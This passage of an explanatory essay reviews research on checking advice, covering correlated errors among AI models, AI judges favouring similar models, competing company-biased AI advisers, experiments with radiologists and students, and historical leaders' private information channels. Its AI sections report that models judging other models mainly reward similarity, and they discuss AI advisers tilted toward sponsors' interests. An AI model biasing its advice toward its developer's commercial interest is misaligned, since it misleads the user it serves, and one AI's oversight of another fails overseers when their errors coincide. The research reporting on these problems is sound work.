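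Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if each persuader can add any further information to what the others reveal, adding persuaders can't reduce what the decision-maker learns, whatever the persuaders want. Without this condition, competition can leave her knowing less. For example, a defence lawyer who could afford only one rough test might not be able to expose the prosecution's weak cases.

### Asking a second AI model

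An official who doubts an AI model's answer can easily ask another company's model the same question. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

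| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| 12,032 from a Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Say an official asks two models 100 questions like those on Helm, and both are wrong on the same 10. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would disagree on about seven of the 10, which would alert her to a problem. At the measured rate, they disagree on only four. On the other six, they give the same wrong answer, and the second opinion makes her more confident in it.

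Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

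They also asked 20 models to rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. If every pair had that correlation, five models would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. They may be worth somewhat more, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error that all the models share.

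Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because they are both right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so a score of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones scored higher, even when they came from different developers. More capable models have since replaced those in both studies, so the figures may not describe current models, but the trend within each study gives no reason to expect more variety from better models.

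Models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without access to the right answers, whether 39 others had answered questions correctly. The tendency remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 percent correct and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

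An official who asks one model to check another may mainly learn how similar the two models are. A human specialist could be less accurate than either model and still provide a more useful second opinion if he makes different mistakes.

### Competition between misaligned AI advisers

The models might also have different biases, perhaps because each company trains its model to serve its own interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues ask when a user can do as well with several biased AI advisers as with one that fully shares her aims.

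They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. If uᵢ is adviser i's payoff from an outcome and u is the user's, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c ≈ u

for every action and every state of the world. She doesn't have to know the weights, and no single adviser has to be close to her.

Their example is a doctor who is choosing between two drugs and consults two AI models, each sponsored by the maker of one of the drugs. Each model's aim is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two aims is the patient's health plus 0.15, whichever drug she prescribes. The 0.15 therefore doesn't affect the choice, so the average matches the doctor's aims exactly.

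The assumption fails if the best treatment is sometimes no drug. The average then includes a bias of 0.15 toward prescribing either drug and no bias toward prescribing neither, and no other weights remove this shared bias. Adding ten more models from drug companies would not help, but adding one sponsored by an insurer that saved money when patients took no drug would, because its bias could offset the others.

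Under this assumption, Collina and colleagues prove three main results:

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, she does equally well in every equilibrium with the biased ones.
- If she reports her views truthfully and only tends to choose better actions over worse ones, she does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could teach her roughly what each action is worth.
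- If she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, whatever the distribution of information.

Earlier results on competing persuaders depended on different assumptions. Ravindran and Cui assumed that the persuaders had directly opposed aims, and Gradwohl and colleagues assumed that each persuader might fully share the decision-maker's aims.

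In all three results, each company commits to how its model will respond in any conversation, as the prosecutor committed to an investigation. The third result also requires the user to work out how good her decisions would be with each adviser. A doctor could do this by comparing patients' recoveries, but a minister choosing a flood barrier may wait decades to find out whether the advice was good.

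Collina and colleagues also tested the assumption about weighted averages. They wrote a prompt to stand for a person's ethical views, had a language model reword it 100 times, and used each version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average of the judgements came much closer to the original prompt's judgements than any single version did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and answers to opinion polls.

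The rewordings all started from the target itself, so their errors had a good chance of cancelling out. Collina and colleagues suggest that real AI models might behave similarly if each developer aims at the user's values and misses at random. But if the misses are correlated, as Kim and colleagues found for factual errors, some of the bias will remain however many models the user consults. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of equally inaccurate models would leave at least 60 percent of one model's average squared error.

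## What people do when they can check advice

In the models, the judge and the minister apply Bayes' rule without mistakes and pay for information only when it is worth the price. The experts rely on this, as the prosecutor did when he kept the judge from ordering a check. Researchers have tested parts of these models, mostly on students, though one large study tested practising radiologists. None of the experiments below tested government officials.

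### Buying information when some of it is free

In Ui's model of a central bank, each extra unit of free public information replaced a unit of the firms' own research. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested whether free information has this effect on individuals. They asked 156 undergraduates in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Each jar held 100 balls, 60 of them in the jar's own colour, so a random draw matched the jar's colour 60 percent of the time. Every student received four free draws and could buy up to five more, at a price that varied by round. Some students saw all four free draws before deciding how many to buy, some saw all four afterwards, and some saw two before and two after.

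The timing matters because a little information often can't change a decision. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue is 69 percent sure that the jar is red. One more ball won't change her guess, and two can at most produce a tie, so she should buy at least three or none. If she has instead seen two red balls and has two free draws to come, she is also 69 percent sure, but one extra ball is worth something because she will switch if it and both free balls are blue. That ball is worth as much to her as three in the first case, so the promise of free information should make her buy more.

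If a student is at even odds, any single ball can decide her guess, so the promise of more free draws is a reason to save her money. The first 24 rounds fit both predictions:

| Balls seen before buying | Free draws to come | Confidence in the likelier colour | Bought at least one | Average number bought | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of one colour, one of the other | 0 | 69% | 35% | 0.85 | 71% |
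| Two of one colour | 2 | 69% | 54% | 1.17 | 73% |
| Two of each | 0 | 50% | 75% | 1.73 | 62% |
| One of each | 2 | 50% | 66% | 1.55 | 65% |
| None | 4 | 50% | 55% | 1.35 | 68% |
| Four of one colour | 0 | 84% | 21% | 0.56 | 88% |

When 84 of the students each went through all three timings, the effect on those who leaned towards one colour was smaller. The share who bought rose from 31 to 41 percent if more free draws were coming. The extra purchases did not make the guesses significantly more accurate in either comparison.

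Free information therefore crowded out paid information only among students who had no leaning. Aycinena and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why courts usually forbid jurors to discuss the evidence until they have heard all of it. A juror who expects to learn more later has a reason to stay attentive now. They cite a field experiment in Arizona in which more jurors seemed to stop making an effort when courts relaxed the rule.

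The students also bought far more than they should have. After four balls of the same colour, only five balls of the other colour could change a guess, so buying made sense only if the price was close to zero. The theory predicted that students would buy in about 3 percent of these cases, but they bought in 21 percent. Risk aversion did not explain the excess. The students did use the balls well once they had them, and about 94 percent of guesses followed the majority colour.

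In this experiment, the share of students who bought information fell from 75 to 35 to 21 percent as their confidence rose from 50 to 69 to 84 percent. The experiment had no biased adviser, but the results suggest that one could discourage most people from investigating by making them more certain, as Matysková and Montes assume. Some people would still investigate. Those extra checks would catch some errors but, like the court's random checks, would do little to discipline the adviser.

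### Checking a biased adviser

Few laboratory experiments give the decision-maker both a biased expert and her own source of information, and persuasion experiments tend to leave out the latter. In a design that Frechette (2017) presented, an urn holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins 2 dollars if she correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, and the sender wins 2 dollars if the receiver guesses red. This is close to the example of the judge and the prosecutor, except that the receiver has no clerk to give her independent information. No laboratory experiment seems to have tested Kolotilin's prediction that a better clerk can leave the judge worse off.

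Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) come closer in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, which reports what they believe is the first experiment on strategic communication to combine cheap talk with hard evidence. In it, 540 students in Nottingham played 30 rounds in pairs that changed each round. The sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. She earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 (9 in another version) or rejecting one that didn't, while the sender earned a point whenever she accepted.

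Some receivers had only the sender's word, some could look at one card of their choice, and some saw one card that the sender chose:

| | Sender's word only | Receiver picks a card | Sender picks a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, threshold 11 | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Right decisions, threshold 9 | 64% | 87% | 83% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully, threshold 11 | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully, threshold 9 | 16% | 19% | 23% |

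Seeing a card helped the receivers a lot, but it hardly made the senders more honest. None of the differences in how often senders told the truth about bad hands was statistically significant. Almost all of the benefit came from receivers having better information, rather than from pressure on senders to be honest.

The senders did change how they lied. When the threshold was 11, a sender with a 7 and a 2 would often claim a 7 and a 4, just enough to reach it, and hope that the receiver checked the 7. At that threshold, the share of senders with bad hands who claimed exactly 11 rose from 22 percent to 42 percent when the receiver could check. Receivers checked the lower claim only about a third of the time. But Burdea and colleagues find that checking the higher claim was close to the best policy against these senders, provided the receiver accepted only if the claim was true and the card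 was high enough.

Receivers who had only the sender's word did slightly worse than if they had ignored it. With the threshold at 11, most hands are bad, so someone who rejected every hand would be right 56 percent of the time, while the receivers were right 52 percent of the time. They could have reached 63 percent by making the best use of the messages, since some senders admitted that their hands were bad. In the cheap-talk models, useless advice does no harm because the decision-maker knows it is useless.

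Who chose the card made no significant difference. A card picked by the sender isn't independent information, but he had to show one, and he nearly always showed the higher one. If that card was low, the receiver knew the hand was probably bad. A sender who was free to show nothing could have misled her more easily.

Checking advice after the event is hard. In an experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022), reporters received private information about an event and made a forecast. Evaluators compared the forecast with what happened and judged how well informed the reporter was. Reporters cared only about this judgment. Many reporters misreported what they knew, even where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium, and evaluators had trouble learning the reporters' strategies. Olszewski's result that a check can make an expert truthful concerned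 experts who want to seem honest, whereas these reporters wanted to seem knowledgeable.

### How much weight people give to advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how people combine their own estimates with an adviser's by comparing their estimates before and after they received advice. People gave the advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting, and they also found that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one.

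This habit reduces accuracy more when the adviser is much better informed than the decision-maker. Suppose the minister and her adviser each estimate the right budget with a typical error of 20 million pounds, and their errors are independent. If she weights the two estimates equally, her typical error falls to about 14 million. If she gives her own 70 percent of the weight, it falls to about 15 million, which is only slightly worse. But suppose the adviser's typical error is only 5 million. The best weighting would bring hers to just under 5 million, while giving her own estimate 70 percent would leave it at about 14 million.

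People don't always favour their own information. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which each participant had a private signal about whether a shared project was worth paying for and heard messages from two others, who could lie. The messages were largely truthful, and many participants followed the majority among their own signal and the two messages. When both messages were favourable but their own signal was not, a large majority tended to contribute.

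With automated advice, people sometimes ignore better evidence in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed problems that it failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were always right. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

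Psychologists call this automation bias. It seems to contradict egocentric discounting, but the tasks differed. Participants in the advice studies had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, whereas someone who relies on an aid to tell her when to look at her instruments may never form one.

### Radiologists and an AI tool

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023, with participants ranging from professionals to online volunteers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. Results were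 also worse for decisions than for creative tasks. These experiments predate current AI models, and an average over so many tasks can't show why the combinations fell short.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test what radiologists do when they can check an AI system's advice. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For each patient, a radiologist saw the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI system's predictions, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had only the image, so the history counts as independent information. A panel of five specialists set the standard for judging the diagnoses, because most of the conditions being diagnosed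 have no definitive test.

The AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to its own, but on average their diagnoses got no better and took about 4 percent longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The average combines cases in which the predictions had very different effects. They improved accuracy when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the system was uncertain. They also made radiologists more accurate if they were unsure, and less accurate if they were already confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Someone who used Bayes' rule correctly would not lose accuracy in this way.

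Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources, working in logarithms of the odds:

new log-odds = 0.88 × (log-odds from own reading) + 0.26 × (strength of the AI evidence)

The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the prediction is if the patient has the condition than if he doesn't. A Bayesian would set both weights to 1, rather than 0.88 and 0.26. If a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having the condition, and then receives a prediction that is nine times as likely if he has it, she should become 90 percent sure. With these weights, she becomes only about 64 percent sure.

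This mistake alone would never make a radiologist worse off with the predictions than without them, because she would still adjust her assessment in the right direction, just not far enough. The mistake did not come from distrust of the system. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output and seen how its accuracy compared with their colleagues', and only 16 percent of those surveyed afterwards thought it inaccurate.

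Their second mistake was treating the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Say 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 40 percent. The AI system, which detected the same shadow, puts it at 30 percent. Since 30 is well above the usual 10, she counts the prediction as new evidence of disease and, by the formula above, raises her estimate to about 50 percent. But if both estimates rest on the same shadow and the system reads shadows more accurately than she does, she should have lowered hers.

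The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. In 23 percent of assessments, treating the prediction as independent of what the radiologist had already seen would move the estimate in the opposite direction from correct updating. The radiologists' average error rose by 0.04 in those cases, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25 percent, where the theory implied that the predictions should help despite this mistake, average error fell by about 0.10.

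About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI system. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would improve. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

### When more information makes decisions worse

In the cheap-talk models, the minister's notebooks could hurt her because the agency changed its advice. The AI system in the radiology experiment had no interests and did not adjust its advice to what the radiologists knew, but extra information still did harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* makes the theoretical case that extra information can worsen the decisions of someone who misjudges how much a recommendation overlaps with what she already knows. It also cites a proof that a persuader could exploit this mistake.

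A budget example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an official's own estimate has a typical error of 15 million pounds and an AI system's has one of 20 million. If she believes their errors are independent, she will give the system's estimate 36 percent of the weight:

| Correlation of their errors | Her typical error after combining them |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10.1 million |
| 0 | 12.0 million |
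| 0.5 | 14.6 million |
| 0.9 | 16.4 million |

At a correlation of 0.9, she would have done better to ignore the system. She can't tell from the two estimates which row applies to her. To find out, someone would have to compare many past estimates from both sources with the correct answers.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a decision-maker who is unsure how good her own information and the AI system's are. They find that the correlation of errors is again a key factor. If the system's errors are negatively correlated with hers, so that it tends to err in the opposite direction, she can combine its information with her own in a way that is certain to improve her decisions on average.

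Another remedy is to stop combining the sources. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each X-ray for one of the conditions, given how radiologists behave. If missing the condition is serious enough, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more patients would benefit from a radiologist who also saw the prediction.

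## Leaders who kept their own channels of information

Those experiments did not study heads of government, who hear from officials whose careers depend on what they report. Many leaders have kept private sources to check what those officials say. Historical records can show where a private source got its information and what the leader did with it, but they seldom show what the leader would have done without it.

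### Sealed letters to the Qing emperors

The Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, learned about the provinces through written reports called memorials. A routine memorial went first to the Transmission Office, outside the palace. Once it was translated, the Grand Secretariat drafted a reply for the emperor to consider. This process caused delays and leaks, so the Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, told trusted officials to write to him directly, according to the National Palace Museum's *The Power Behind Secret Palace Memorials*.

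Elliott (2001), in *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*, describes how these secret letters travelled. The official had to write the letter himself, and a private courier carried it in a locked box or sealed envelope to an office at the edge of the inner palace. The emperor wrote his comments on it in red ink and sent it back.

The letters bypassed the offices that handled routine reports, but serving officials still wrote them. The emperor gained mainly because officials could secretly inform on one another. Officials could also use the letters to flatter him. In 1689, while Kangxi toured the south, the grand secretary Isangga wrote from Beijing that people thought the emperor had surpassed the sage kings of antiquity. Kangxi answered eight of Isangga's eleven surviving letters with a single word, "Acknowledged".

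Kangxi also influenced what his informants told him. Guy (2021) describes in *Heard on the Wind* how Kangxi signalled in 1688 that he would accept hearsay accusations against officials. In response, the official Guo Xiu accused some of the most powerful men at court. Kangxi heard charges that might never have reached him otherwise, but ambitious officials also learned what he wanted to hear.

### A secret report on illegal taxes

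Local finance shows both the uses and the limits of the letters. Magistrates had too little money to run their offices, so they added illegal surcharges to taxes and often spent tax revenue they should have sent on. Two checks should have exposed the missing money. The Board of Revenue examined each province's annual accounts, and every new magistrate had to weigh the silver his predecessor left and report any shortage.

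In *The Magistrate's Tael*, Zelin (1984) explains why neither check worked. Provincial governors relied on payments from magistrates, so they protected those magistrates and forced new ones to accept short accounts. The new magistrates usually agreed because they expected to need the same protection. The Board's staff approved bad accounts for a fee and rejected good ones if nobody paid.

Kangxi knew about the surcharges and had twice warned officials against collecting them. In a secret letter, the governor-general Nian Gengyao told him that they had reached 40 or 50 percent of the regular tax in his region, and proposed legalising them so that magistrates could cover their costs. Kangxi had privately told another official that 10 percent seemed tolerable. But he turned Nian down, because he thought even a reply to a secret letter would set a precedent and he did not want a reputation for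 approving surcharges. His reasoning in this case seems to be an exception to the historian Beatrice Bartlett's view, cited by Elliott, that secret letters let emperors make decisions without setting precedents.

When the Kangxi emperor died, the state treasury held only 8 million taels of silver, about 27 percent of the central government's annual tax revenue. His son, the Yongzheng emperor, set up a separate audit office under his favourite brother, his uncle and two senior officials. Its staff of about 15 examined the Boards in Beijing as well as the provinces. Investigators found more than 600,000 taels missing from local treasuries in Shandong, and elsewhere granaries that existed only in the accounts.

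Yongzheng then adopted much of Nian's proposal, letting provinces keep a fixed surcharge and use it for higher salaries and local expenses. Zelin credits the secret letters with giving the emperor better information and more control. But she argues that the reform also needed a new emperor with a different approach, and a campaign against deficits that exposed how officials really paid for local government. Kangxi had kept his policy even though he already knew the most important fact.

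The audit office closed in 1725, when Yongzheng was satisfied that he had corruption under control. Its work went back to the Board of Revenue, whose staff had taken the fees.

The secret letters lasted longer but gradually lost their secrecy. The main archive catalogue that Elliott describes for Kangxi's 61-year reign lists 91 people who wrote to him in Manchu, while the equivalent catalogue for Yongzheng's 13-year reign lists 271. As more officials gained the right to send them, the letters carried more ordinary business, and the emperor's councillors and their clerks began to read them and draft his replies. By the nineteenth century, the letters had almost replaced the routine system they were meant to bypass.

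### The sorcery scare of 1768

Yongzheng's son, the Qianlong emperor, also suspected that his officials were hiding things from him. *Philip Kuhn* (Jenne, 2024) reviews *Soulstealers*, Kuhn's history of the sorcery scare of 1768. Rumours spread that year that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off men's braids. Most local officials thought this was peasant superstition and were slow to report it. But the dynasty required men to wear the braid as a sign of submission, and Qianlong suspected a rebellion. He was shocked that the news had taken so long to reach him, and he took over the investigation.

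The officials might have stayed silent about a real conspiracy because ignoring a crime was often safer than reporting it, even though they could be punished for failing to report or prosecute one. They would also have said little if there was no conspiracy. In the disclosure models, a decision-maker can treat silence as a bad sign only if she knows that the expert probably has something to show, but Qianlong treated the officials' silence as a bad sign without knowing this.

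Under pressure from Qianlong, officials arrested dozens of people, many of them beggars and wandering monks, and tortured them for confessions. Even the emperor doubted what prisoners said while interrogators were breaking their ankles. The campaign ended after a few months without proving any case of sorcery, and by then several of the accused had died or been permanently injured. The officials who ignored the rumours had been right, and by trying to bypass them, the emperor got worse information than they had given him.

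### Roosevelt's rivals and informants

Franklin Roosevelt, US president from 1933 to 1945, got competing accounts by giving people overlapping jobs. In the second volume of *The Age of Roosevelt*, the historian Arthur Schlesinger describes how the new federal agencies of the 1930s encroached on one another and on the cabinet departments. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins ran separate public works programmes and competed for the same money. Schlesinger admits the arrangement was untidy, but he argues that it attracted bold people and drove them to do better work.

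Roosevelt also questioned friends, visitors and his wife Eleanor, who travelled widely and told him what she saw. Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) explains that a president might go to this trouble because his position is so unusual that he can't count on anyone else to notice what matters to his power.

Neustadt quotes a former aide whom Roosevelt would ask to look into something complicated. When the aide came back days later with a discovery, he would find that Roosevelt already knew it and something else besides. Roosevelt usually didn't say how he knew. After one or two such meetings, the aide became much more careful about his facts.

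Of these cases, Roosevelt's gives the clearest sign that a leader's private information made his advisers more careful. In the Nottingham card experiment, senders were hardly more honest when their messages might be checked, but they changed partners every round. Roosevelt's aides had to face him again, and they never knew what he had already heard.

Roosevelt's informants were separate from the departments, but some had their own reasons for talking, as Ickes did when the subject was waste in Hopkins's programme. It is also hard to name a major decision that Roosevelt changed because of a private report, and the accounts describe his methods of staying informed better than their effects.

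The method took a lot of Roosevelt's time. By 1936 the number of new agencies had overwhelmed him, and he asked for help, as Stone recounts in *Hail to the Chiefs*. A committee proposed a personal staff who would issue no orders and make no decisions, and over the next two years he recruited six aides. According to Brookings (2020), the White House staff has since grown from about forty informal aides under Roosevelt to 450 specialists, and presidents have become more dependent on it. The staff began as a way to keep track of the departments, but a president now needs to check its reports too.

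### Churchill's statisticians

During the Second World War, every government department sent Winston Churchill figures, and each department had its own way of counting. In 1939, as the minister in charge of the navy, he set up a small statistical office under Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and friend. According to a catalogue of Lindemann's papers from the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), the office drew charts, answered Churchill's questions at short notice and read all the cabinet papers on economic matters to find points he might want to raise. When he became prime minister in 1940, he kept the office outside the normal machinery of government.

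Lindemann sent Churchill about five written minutes a week in early 1941. In number 238, dated 20 February, Lindemann (1941) reported on sinkings of ships in convoys and of ships sailing alone. By 3 April, when he reported on German and Italian shipping losses, the numbering had reached 268.

Most of the office's figures came from the departments it was checking, so it could catch a misleading total but not a fact a department had never recorded. It helped Churchill mainly by directing his attention. The customer in Persson's example, who had time to study only two topics in a long disclosure statement, needed the same kind of help.

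The best-documented success involved evidence that official advisers had barely used. Bomber crews reported hitting their targets in Germany. In 1941 Lindemann asked a civil servant, D. M. Butt, to compare their claims with more than 600 photographs taken from the bombers during raids. In August, Butt reported that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Churchill sent the report to the head of the air force and asked him to give it urgent attention. Within weeks Churchill wrote that bombing alone might not decide the war.

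Lindemann could also mislead Churchill. In March 1942, he estimated that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought the estimate was five or six times too high. Churchill was poorly placed to judge who was right because he had "only the shakiest grasp of science", according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*. Lindemann's estimate probably did more to defend the bombing of cities than to start it, because the air force had already received orders to attack them in February. Still, Churchill had no check on Lindemann equivalent to his private check on the air force.

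### Intercepts without analysts

Churchill also wanted to read German messages himself. British codebreakers were reading part of the traffic that German forces enciphered on Enigma machines, and in 1940 he asked to see everything they decrypted. There was far too much, so the head of the secret service sent him a daily selection. Churchill could read these messages without waiting for military analysts to interpret them, but he still relied on someone else to select them.

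In early 1941, the British cabinet agreed unanimously to send troops to help Greece. Gilbert (2010), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, concludes that it would not have done so without these decrypted messages. The messages were accurate about the German threat in the Balkans. But the Germans overran Greece in April, the British had to evacuate, and the expedition had weakened their army in Libya just as General Rommel attacked there.

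Some historians defend the decision on political grounds, because Britain had promised to help Greece. The case still shows that better information can change a decision without improving the result. The cabinet learned from the decrypts that the Germans were coming, but not whether a small British force would stop them.

### Stalin in 1941

Joseph Stalin had excellent sources before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and he dismissed them. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, warned of an attack, as did an agent inside German air force headquarters. On 17 June, the head of state security forwarded the air force agent's report that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin wrote on it, in obscene terms, that the source was spreading disinformation. He did not put the frontier armies on alert until the night of the attack.

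Stalin believed Britain wanted to draw him into its war with Germany and would plant false warnings to do it. Churchill's warning in April, based partly on decrypts, seemed to him to be one of these. His suspicion led him to discount each report and to count many independent reports as one.

Suppose he thought there was a 10 percent chance of an attack that summer, and that a warning was 90 percent likely to reach him if an attack was coming and 60 percent likely if not. One warning would raise his estimate to only about 14 percent. Ten warnings from independent sources would raise it to more than 85 percent. But if he believed that all the warnings came from the same British campaign, his estimate would stay at about 14 percent however many arrived.

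Stalin's officials made this worse. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent him a summary in which he described German plans quite accurately but concluded that talk of war that spring was disinformation from the British, or perhaps the Germans. Stalin's police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors, so Golikov had a strong reason to add a conclusion that Stalin would like. The agents abroad were independent of one another and of the Germans, but Golikov, who interpreted their reports for Stalin, was not free to disagree with him.

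### The Pentagon's second opinion on Iraq

Before the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, the CIA and other agencies told the government that they had found no operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, had his staff review the evidence again, and they concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a "mature, symbiotic" relationship. A press release from Senator Carl Levin (2007), a leading critic of the war, quotes the Pentagon inspector general's finding that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had both disavowed that conclusion.

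Accounts often attribute this work to the Office of Special Plans, a unit under Feith. A Senate report, *Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008), also covers another of his units, the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, which did much of the work on al-Qaeda.

Feith's staff had no spies of their own and reread reports the agencies had already collected, giving more weight to some that the agencies doubted. One concerned an alleged meeting in Prague between a leader of the September 11 attacks and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies were sceptical that the meeting had happened, but according to Senator Carl Levin, Feith's office called it "key" evidence. Officials who heard from both might have mistaken two readings of the same report for two independent sources.

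The inspector general found that Feith's office had been predisposed to find a link, as Thomas reported for Voice of America. When its staff briefed the director of the CIA, they left out a slide criticising how the agencies had assessed the evidence, so the people best able to answer the criticism did not see it. They included the slide when they gave the briefing at the White House.

Feith rejected the inspector general's conclusion that this work was inappropriate. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon aide's prewar work faulted*, that the conclusion would discourage officials from asking hard questions about the CIA. According to The Washington Times (2007), his successor, Eric Edelman, argued that the work broke no law or directive and that the defence secretary and his deputy had ordered it. The inspector general agreed that the work was legal and authorised.

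Feith was right that leaders need to be able to question their intelligence agencies. The CIA's judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was wrong. But his superiors ordered the review, so it was no check on what they already believed. Levin says the administration used the assessments to argue publicly for war, but this does not show that it would have decided differently without them.

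### Alexander George's case for multiple advocacy

A leader can have his official advisers argue in front of him instead of keeping a private source. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) says the president has to make sure that someone argues for each serious option. He also has to compensate when some advisers have fewer resources than others, since a department with hundreds of analysts can easily overwhelm one with ten, and notice when the process is going wrong before it affects his choice. George lists nine ways the process can go wrong, including relying on a single channel of information and letting only a plan's supporters examine its assumptions.

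In April 1961, John F. Kennedy approved an invasion of Cuba by exiles whom the CIA had trained. The officials who planned the landing at the Bay of Pigs also judged its chances of success, and the CIA's intelligence analysts had no part in assessing it. The invasion failed within three days. Kennedy then strengthened his White House staff and told the military chiefs to give him advice that went beyond narrow military questions.

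In October 1962, after spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy's advisers argued for nearly a week before he announced a response. Kennedy and many of them had at first favoured an air strike, but he chose a naval blockade. The debate probably changed the decision, but it gave no one new facts, because they all depended on the same intelligence. None of them knew that the Soviet forces already had short-range nuclear warheads on the island, which would have made an invasion far more dangerous than they thought.

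I. M. Destler replied to George in the same journal with *Comment* (Destler 1972), whose subtitle refers to the scheme's "limits and costs". An obvious drawback is the demand on the president's time, which Roosevelt's method had used up by 1936. A president who had to hear a full debate on every issue would decide very few, so somebody has to choose which issues get a debate. That person then has much of the influence George wanted to spread around.

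Rivalry is another problem, because advisers who expect to argue against each other may withhold information to use later or exaggerate to balance their opponents, as the strategic advisers in the earlier models do. A later reassessment, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, treats destructive conflict and excessive conformity as equal dangers. It also finds that devil's advocacy, in which a leader assigns someone to argue against a plan, helps somewhat but is hard to put into practice.

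Open debate also makes leaks more likely, because more people know the plans and those who lose the argument have a reason to talk. For this reason, Kennedy kept his discussions about the missiles to a small group. Secrecy was also why so few people had examined the Bay of Pigs plan. A leader who expects leaks may therefore exclude the people who would have found a plan's mistakes.

### The trouble with famous cases

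These cases are a poor guide to how often private channels help. People remember them because something dramatic happened, and a private source makes a good story whether or not it mattered. Suppose 100 leaders keep private channels and 100 do not, and in each group ten make famously good decisions and ten make famously bad ones. The channels have made no difference, but a historian of secret intelligence will study only the first group, and will find ten triumphs and ten disasters in which a private source seems to have played a part.

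The surviving records are also uneven. Historians can study the Qing letters because Yongzheng had officials send them back to the palace for storage, according to Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial*. Roosevelt heard much of his information in conversations that nobody wrote down. Other private channels may have worked for years without leaving any records.

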